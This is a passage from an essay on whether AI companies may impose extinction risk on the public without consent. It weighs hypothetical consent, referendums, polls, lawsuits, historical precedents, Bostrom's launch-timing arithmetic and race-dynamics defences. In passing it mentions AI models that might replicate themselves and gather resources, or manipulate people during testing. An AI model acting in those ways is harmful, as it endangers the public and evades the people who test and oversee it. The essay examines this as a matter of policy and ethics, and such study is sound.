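A defender of imposing the risk could argue that people would consent if they thought about it clearly, even if they haven't actually consented. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, and political theorists often use it to justify institutions that nobody agreed to.

The usual objection to hypothetical consent, which Wong traces to Ronald Dworkin, is that people have not actually agreed. If the reasons for a policy are good enough that everyone would accept it, we can appeal directly to those reasons, and the imaginary agreement adds nothing. Enoch (2018), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, thinks such objections fail. He separates two things we might value in autonomy: sovereignty, which is roughly having the final say over your own life, and non-alienation, which is living in a way that fits your deepest commitments. A good guess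 about what you would have wanted can protect non-alienation. If a friend orders exactly what you would have chosen at a restaurant, you will enjoy the meal, but you still did not choose it.

The complaint against the AI companies is mostly about sovereignty. Altman voiced it himself in a 2016 interview in which he suggested an elected governance board, saying that if he weren't involved he would be asking, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" Torres quotes this in Truthdig and lists OpenAI's actual board members, who include a retired general and several current or former executives. Altman's question would still be fair even if they guessed correctly what the rest of the world wants.

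They probably could not guess correctly anyway, because people's Faust parameters differ. Wong raises a similar difficulty about geoengineering, where the choice depends on people's ideas of a good life and a good society, and reasonable people disagree about both. Hypothetical consent is most useful when we cannot ask the person, as with an unconscious patient, but most adults alive today have opinions about AI and could be asked.

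### A vote, and the people it would miss

The remaining option is to ask people directly, in a vote. Voters would need an honest account of the risk and a question that included slower and safer options, and a no vote would have to bind the companies. They would not need to understand neural networks, just as a passenger can say how much danger she will accept for a faster journey without understanding gearboxes.

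A majority still could not authorise everything. Wong cites the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's point that consent cannot normally justify slavery. A vote on a small risk that everyone shares is much more defensible. A majority loses the right to accept danger on behalf of the minority at some level of risk between small and near-certain death, but no theory of democracy specifies that level.

Children could not vote on whether to accept the risk. In medicine, parents consent for their children, but only within limits set by the child's interests. A sixty-year-old who hopes AI will cure his bad heart would be a poor judge of what is good for his healthy granddaughter.

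The consent argument is weak when campaigners extend it to future generations, as they sometimes do. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, argues that the debate about whether future people would consent to genetic engineering is "mired in philosophical confusion", and that informed consent gives no reason to restrict it. People who do not exist cannot refuse anything, and if their lack of consent ruled out AI, it would also rule out a pause, which would shape their lives too. If AI killed everyone, these people would never exist to have a complaint, so although losing them may be the worst thing about extinction, their lack of consent cannot be the reason.

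Foreigners are a much stronger case, because they exist and can object. A referendum in the United States would leave out about 96% of the people at risk. A treaty would do better, since governments of countries without a frontier lab could at least negotiate for their citizens. But dictatorships sign treaties too, and a dictator's signature is poor evidence that his people have agreed. Even a treaty would therefore be an imperfect form of collective authorisation, though far better than what exists now.

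### Opinion and authority in late 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". It did not specify how to measure buy-in. The institute, which campaigns on this issue, also commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults. In it, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, and only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. The 64% combines people who want proof of safety first with people who want a permanent ban, so it does not measure support for never building superhuman AI.

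A year later, in a poll with no campaigner behind it, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Associated Press, 2026). Eight in ten thought the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Only about half thought promoting innovation was highly important, and slightly fewer said the same about competing with China.

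Torres goes too far in concluding from polls like these that the public would probably end the whole enterprise if it had a vote. Someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting it to stop, and not everyone who worries about AI is worried about extinction. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota who was mainly afraid of losing his job to self-driving trucks.

A poll cannot authorise or forbid anything. The respondents speak only for themselves, they answer in seconds, often without having heard the arguments, and nobody has to act on the result. If 64% had said that AI was moving too slowly, the companies would not have gained the right to risk the lives of the other 36%. Campaigners can't treat a poll as binding when it favours them either, but they don't need to. Premise 3 is only that consent is missing, and polls are good evidence against the claim that the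 public has quietly agreed.

Several bills before Congress would create something closer to real authorisation, including one that would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but none had passed by early December 2026. Approval before release might come too late. Häggström points out that a company's own staff have to use a model to test it, so a model good at manipulating people could do damage before any regulator had seen it.

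Some opponents have gone to court instead. On 12 November 2026 a group of nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court in San Francisco to bar them from developing more advanced models. The nonprofits relied on California's law against unfair business practices and accused the companies of creating a public nuisance, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit was not based on the companies' failure to ask anyone's permission. If the nonprofits win, a judge will have stopped this development under a law that legislators wrote for other purposes, and the public will still not have decided how much risk to accept.

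Nine states have brought their own suits against OpenAI. Eight want an order against self-improving AI unless the company can ensure that the AI is aligned with human values, and the ninth, Florida, has asked a judge to require outside oversight of new models. State attorneys general answer to the public in a way that nonprofits do not, so they have a somewhat better claim to speak for it, but only for the people of those nine states.

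### Other dangerous technologies

The record is more mixed than the nonprofits suggest in their complaint, where they say that no other industry enjoys "the right to self-regulate the development of such dangerous products".

| Technology | Estimated risk | Who decided | Whom they asked | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity nuclear test, 1945 | Igniting the atmosphere: very unlikely, no agreed figure | Leaders of a secret military project | Physicists on the project | The project's leaders and the US government |
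| Brookhaven particle collider, 2000 | Destroying the Earth: below 1 in 50 million | The laboratory and its government funders | Physicists | The laboratory and its funders |
| Geoengineering | Deeply uncertain | Nobody yet, for the whole planet | Ideally, everyone affected | No individual, once it starts |
| Nuclear power in the US | Regulator's goal: core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years | A regulator that Congress created | The public, through hearings | The regulator |
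| Medicines | Varies by drug; companies measure it in trials | A regulator | Trial volunteers and patients | The regulator, each volunteer and each patient |

The Trinity test is the closest precedent for a few people risking everyone's life. Before the first nuclear explosion, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that it might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and found this very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". Häggström sees an eerie parallel in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged that the model probably could not yet replicate itself and gather resources, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks", and released the model anyway. Häggström gives slightly too much weight to the physicists' last sentence, since their report is dated 1946, a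 year after the test.

According to the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, the project leader Arthur Compton would have called off the bomb if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million. A 1% risk is more than 3,000 times as high. The US government took a risk of this kind with the Trinity test without asking the public, but it did so in secret during a world war, so the test is a poor precedent for a company with paying customers.

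Particle colliders are a better precedent for the defender. Before the Brookhaven collider opened, some people feared that it might create a kind of matter that would consume the planet. One group of physicists used evidence from space to argue that the chance was below 1 in 50 million. This was an upper limit, and most physicists thought the real chance was essentially zero. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent objected that the limit was not reassuring. With six billion people alive, a 1-in-50-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths, and few laboratories would get permission for an experiment with that expected toll. He calculated that the risk would have to be no more than about one in a thousand trillion per year to match ordinary policy on radiation hazards.

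The collider ran without a public vote, so societies do let scientists proceed without consent when the feared catastrophe is sufficiently unlikely. But a 1% risk is 500,000 times the limit that Kent considered too lax. When opponents tried to stop a later machine, the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, a US appeals court ruled against them in 2010 because they had shown only a speculative fear of harm. Lawyers for the AI companies may try a similar argument, but the leader of an AI company has told interviewers there is a 25% chance of things going really badly, and no collider director ever said that.

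Geoengineering also poses a planetary risk, but its researchers have addressed the question of consent, which AI developers have mostly skipped. Wong reports that the Oxford Principles, a leading set of guidelines in the field, tell scientists to notify and consult the people their research affects and "ideally" to obtain their prior informed consent. These guidelines are for research, which is less dangerous than deployment. *Earned Consent* (Pacaol and Tumulak, 2026) argues that consent is not absolute and that others can sometimes override it. People in this debate disagree about when a refusal should count, but they agree that the question of consent has to be faced.

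Licensed industries are the strongest counterexample to the version of the argument that requires each person's consent. Someone who lives near a nuclear power station cannot veto it, yet few people think that makes every such station illegitimate. Medicines come closer to individual consent because each patient can refuse a drug, but this is possible only because a drug mostly affects the person who takes it. Companies in both industries must satisfy an outside body that can refuse approval before the public is exposed to the danger, whereas frontier AI has no such body.

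Sometimes voters have held that power themselves. In 1978 Austria held a referendum on whether to switch on a nuclear power station it had finished building at Zwentendorf. The vote was 50.5% against, and the station never opened. The country accepted the result despite the narrow margin and the great deal of money wasted. Austrians had no vote on the reactors that Czechoslovakia went on to open a short drive from the border.

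## Replies from existing risks, benefits and competition

A defender of the companies can agree that it is normally wrong to risk everyone's life without asking, but reject premise 4, which holds that no special justification applies to AI. One common justification is that people already face deadly risks they never consented to, such as cancer, ageing, war and pandemics, and advanced AI might reduce all of them.

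People didn't consent to existing dangers either, but that alone does very little to justify imposing a new one. Nobody imposes old age on anyone, and a man who plays Russian roulette on a stranger can't excuse himself by saying that she might have had a heart attack anyway. He would have a better defence if pulling the trigger also had a good chance of curing her heart disease. So the reply from existing risks depends on how much AI would benefit the people it endangers.

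### What a 2% risk would buy

In *Should GPT exist?*, Scott Aaronson put his well-known "Faust parameter" at 2%, meaning he would accept an extinction risk that high if everyone got to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Longer lives were not part of the original trade. Someone who cares more about seeing her grandchildren grow up than about understanding quantum gravity could reasonably put her own parameter at zero.

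A few weeks later, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson gave about a 2% chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. If the two chances are equal, AI leaves the total risk of extinction roughly unchanged, and the case for going ahead has to rest on its other benefits.

Aaronson also thought, even before AI, that the chance of an existential catastrophe this century was far above 2%. But he imagines the survivors of such a catastrophe "huddled around the fire", so his estimate includes disasters that some people live through. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On extinction risk over time and AI* thinks the near-term risk of literal extinction from anything except AI is "vanishingly small". If so, the other extinction risks are too small for AI to make up for its own by removing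 them.

Häggström answered Aaronson that 2% risks add up, so that after about 35 releases extinction is more likely than survival. The same commenter replies that a successful superintelligence would not be "just another draw out of the extinction urn", because it could make the world so safe that nobody would ever have to draw again. This may be true of the last system in the series, but it doesn't reduce the risk from the releases before it. A developer also can't promise that its success would stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI unless it plans to control their research, which would also need consent.

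### Bostrom's operation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made him one of the best-known writers on AI risk, makes a much more detailed case for accepting that risk in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead likens humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The operation might kill the patient, but without it he will probably die within months, and if it works he gains many years of better health.

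Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%.

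That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%. It also falls if people care less about the distant future. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the threshold in the 1,400-year case is about 44%.

Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. Let *p* be the risk today, *r* the rate at which it falls, *m₀* the yearly death rate before the launch and *m₁* the rate after it. The best delay is then (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m₀* + *r*)/(*m₀* − *m₁*)] years, or zero if that is negative. He sets *m₀* at 2.5%, so the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying during each year of waiting. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes only a tenth of a percentage point, so it is better to launch at once. If it starts at 20%, the best delay is eight months,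 and if it starts at 50%, the best delay is more than nine years.

In later versions of the model, he assumes that researchers would learn fastest once they could test the finished system. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before full deployment. This pause would be much later and shorter than the one campaigners want, and the risk at launch can still be high. In one of his more cautious calculations, the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The best time to launch is after about eight years, when the chance of killing everyone is still 21%.

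Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but a summary can easily lose that caveat. For example, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2026) summarised the paper in issue 445 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, under a heading that ended "so we should go for it".

### What a five-year delay would cost

Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. As a rough estimate, using 60 million a year, a five-year pause might result in 300 million deaths if the delayed AI would have ended all deaths. An extinction risk of 3.75% has the same expected toll, because 3.75% of eight billion people is 300 million.

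On this accounting, a five-year pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the extinction risk by more than 3.75 percentage points. If safety research cut the risk by a tenth each year, the pause would lower a 20% risk to about 12%, which easily meets that threshold. It would lower a 5% risk only to about 3%, and a drop of about 2 points is too small to justify the pause.

The calculation assumes that AI would end every death, including deaths from war and car crashes. If AI prevented only a tenth of them, the break-even figure would be less than 0.4%. The calculation also counts a 90-year-old's death the same as a baby's, ignores future generations, and assumes the pause has no other effects. It does not require cures to reach everyone on the first day. If they took ten years to spread, a five-year pause would still delay them by five years, and people would die in the meantime.

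Bostrom's timing model also assumes too many deaths. A constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives a life expectancy of 40 years, but among eight billion people it would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today are young or middle-aged and won't die for decades, so far fewer of them would die during a short delay than his model implies. With the real death rate of about 0.8% a year, his formula gives a best delay of about eleven years instead of eight months for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year. The best delay is probably somewhat shorter than that, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but Bostrom's method still supports a much longer wait than he reports.

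### A patient chooses for himself

Even a favourable total would not answer a complaint about consent. Bostrom says in a footnote that his extinction risk could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The same arithmetic would then favour killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. A shared gamble is fairer because everyone faces the same odds, but some people have much more to gain from taking it soon.

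Suppose launching advanced AI today carries a 10% risk of extinction, and that risk would fall to 3.5% over ten years. A healthy 20-year-old has less than a 1% chance of dying while she waits, so she is much better off with a later launch. A man with a year to live will be dead by then, so his only hope is a launch now. Under Hansson's condition that a risk must work to the advantage of each person exposed to it, the man's gain from launching now does not make up for the woman's loss.

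Bostrom recognises this conflict. He says that old, sick or poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best launch date earlier. That is a reasonable view about whose interests should come first, but someone still needs the authority to act on it.

In his published reply, *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", which he thinks shows a "shockingly elitist mindset". He suspects that most people would think it mad to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He calls it paternalism to override them because their "true" interests favour a launch, and he asks for consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. Häggström has no survey to support his guess about what people would say, and he is too quick to see elitism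 in an omission. A voter deciding whether to accept the risk would want to know what she might gain from it.

A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made a similar objection, that Bostrom lets a social planner decide when to operate and ignores what the patient wants. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that studying the trade-offs can help him make it. He added that the real decision about AI will probably come from a process that is not "maximally legitimate". This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it gives up the patient's consent, which is the part of the surgery comparison that would have helped the companies. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if she is certain that the operation would help him. Superintelligence would also be a single operation for everybody, so the man with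 a year to live can't have it unless the 20-year-old undergoes it too.

### A pause also binds people who never agreed to it

Aaronson asks the campaigners their own question. People have now seen what generative AI can do, he writes, so "by what right does anyone take it away?" A pause would apply to everyone, including researchers who want to continue and patients hoping for a cure, who haven't been asked for their consent either.

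The complaint is most persuasive when it concerns enforcement. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accuses them of "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". They want governments to criminalise AI research and supervise anyone who owns more than eight of the most advanced AI chips. They also want an international coalition to destroy rogue data centres, with airstrikes if necessary, even at the risk of nuclear war. That would impose a risk of death on people who have not consented to it. Campaigners who support such strikes have to justify them to those people, just as they ask the companies to justify AI.

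A treaty that enforced a pause through inspections and chip controls would be easier to defend than one that relied on bombing. Bostrom worries about milder versions too, because the institutions enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism, and a temporary halt could become a permanent ban. These are good reasons to limit the enforcers' powers and set an end date. But all laws bind some people who voted against them, and a pause enacted by a legislature or agreed by treaty would at least have some claim to public approval.

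Supporters of a pause can answer that patients who lose a cure have a different complaint from people exposed to extinction risk, because doing harm is morally different from allowing it. Pushing a man into a river is worse than failing to pull him out, and on this view a pause allows patients to die of their disease but does not kill them.

That answer is a little too simple, because a government that enforces a pause actively stops work that might help people, rather than just failing to help. If a gunman stops a surgeon mid-operation and the patient dies, the gunman has wronged the patient, even though the patient died of the disease. But if a brilliant scientist retires early, the people she might have cured have no claim against her. A pause resembles the first case because the government uses force, and the second because the cure does not yet exist.

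Suppose the police stop an ambulance from speeding along a crowded pavement, and the patient inside dies. They prevented his rescue, but he had no right to a rescue that put so many pedestrians in danger. Similarly, whether a pause in AI development wrongs the sick depends on whether it was permissible to risk extinction on their behalf. So AI companies can't appeal to the harm a pause would do to the sick to show that the risk is permissible, unless they have already shown that the benefits justify the risk to everyone exposed to it.

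The two sides also disagree about the baseline for judging whether a pause or a launch makes someone worse off. If the baseline is ordinary life without superintelligence, a pause takes nothing from the sick, while extinction takes 40 years from the average person. But if it is a successful launch, everyone who dies during the pause has lost centuries. Bostrom is right that no risk-free baseline exists, but it doesn't follow that people are entitled to whatever the companies would have produced. When a clean-air law raises the price of a factory's goods, we don't usually say that the law has wronged the customers.

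Still, if AI really could cure people who are dying now, a pause would be a great sacrifice for them. Regulators already impose a similar sacrifice on patients who die while a promising drug is in trials. A government that paused AI could reduce the harm by paying for more medical research and exempting specialised medical AI. Bostrom's reasoning supports this. He says that if we became confident that age-related decline would soon slow by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most of us could expect to live to see it.

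### Someone else will build it

The companies' other main defence is that stopping would achieve nothing, because a rival would build the same thing. Altman gave a version of this defence in 2019, saying that "technology happens because it is possible". Häggström accepts that this thinking helps to explain the companies' behaviour, but points out that it does not automatically excuse it. He compares them to people who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by betraying the other, but both are worse off if they both betray than if they both cooperate.

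The companies have also helped to make the defence true. Häggström recounts that OpenAI began partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and that Anthropic and xAI later began out of distrust of OpenAI. Each founder could say that someone less trustworthy was already building superintelligence, but each new company added to the competition.

Even if it makes no difference whether one company stops, that doesn't clear the company of blame. Each of ten men in a firing squad could truthfully say that the prisoner would die even if he didn't shoot. Yet together they kill him, and it would be strange to conclude that nobody did anything wrong. A man who joins the squad to unload the rifles has a much better defence, because he is trying to make the prisoner safer.

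Joe Carlsmith offers this better kind of defence. He spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that funds AI safety work. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), he explained that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He thinks the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has a significant chance of destroying humanity's future, and he supports restraint in developing it. But he also thinks he may be able to do the most good from inside the company.

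Holly Elmore responded on X with "Sellout" and called the essay "grade A cope". Those are insults rather than arguments, but there is a serious worry behind them. A respected safety researcher who joins a company may make its models safer, but may also make the company look more responsible and its products easier to sell. It is hard for anyone to judge whether the researcher lowers the risk overall, especially for someone who has just accepted the job.

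Even if Carlsmith's defence of himself succeeds, it doesn't automatically extend to his employer, Anthropic. The company trains frontier models as well as trying to make them safe, so it adds to the risk as well as working to reduce it. Anthropic can argue that the world is safer with a careful company in the lead. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% if a careless company wins the race and 15% if Anthropic does. Anthropic's participation then looks beneficial, unless the race would have been slower without it and the risk only 10%. A company that defends itself as the lesser evil also has to show that it had no better option, and an obvious alternative is to press for limits that bind its rivals as well as itself.

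Another option is to slow down alone. Suppose a leading company put off training its next model for six weeks to work on safety while its rivals carried on, and this delayed dangerous AI by only two or three days.

In that case the companies would be right that one of them can do little alone to change when dangerous AI arrives, but a company may still be able to use the delay to make its own part in the race safer. If we generously assume that AI would end all deaths, a delay of two or three days would mean between 340,000 and 510,000 more deaths. The delay would be justified if the extra safety work lowered the extinction risk by about 1 in 20,000, which six weeks of work at a leading company might well do.

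Felix De Simone told the rally at the Capitol that it doesn't matter who builds superintelligence first, because "this is a race with no winners". He is right if superintelligence is almost certain to kill everyone. If the risk of extinction is 10%, there is a 90% chance that somebody wins, and who wins could matter a lot. Some Americans fear a world ruled by China more than they fear extinction. They are entitled to that preference, but it doesn't give them the right to accept the risk for a Brazilian who would rather live under either country's rule than die.

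If no company can stop the race alone, the main duty to stop it falls on governments, which can make all the companies in a country slow down together. But governments face the same problem with one another. De Simone replies that rivals have made such agreements before, citing the ban on above-ground nuclear tests that followed the Cuban missile crisis. France and China stayed out of that treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. The treaty still helped, because fewer tests meant less fallout. A single country that stayed out of a treaty on superintelligence, however, could endanger everybody, unless the others could keep it from getting enough chips.

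AI companies still have a duty even if the main one falls on governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings* whom two hobbits try to rouse before an army cuts down his forest. Amodei is right to try to rouse governments, but his company, unlike the hobbits, is helping to create the danger.
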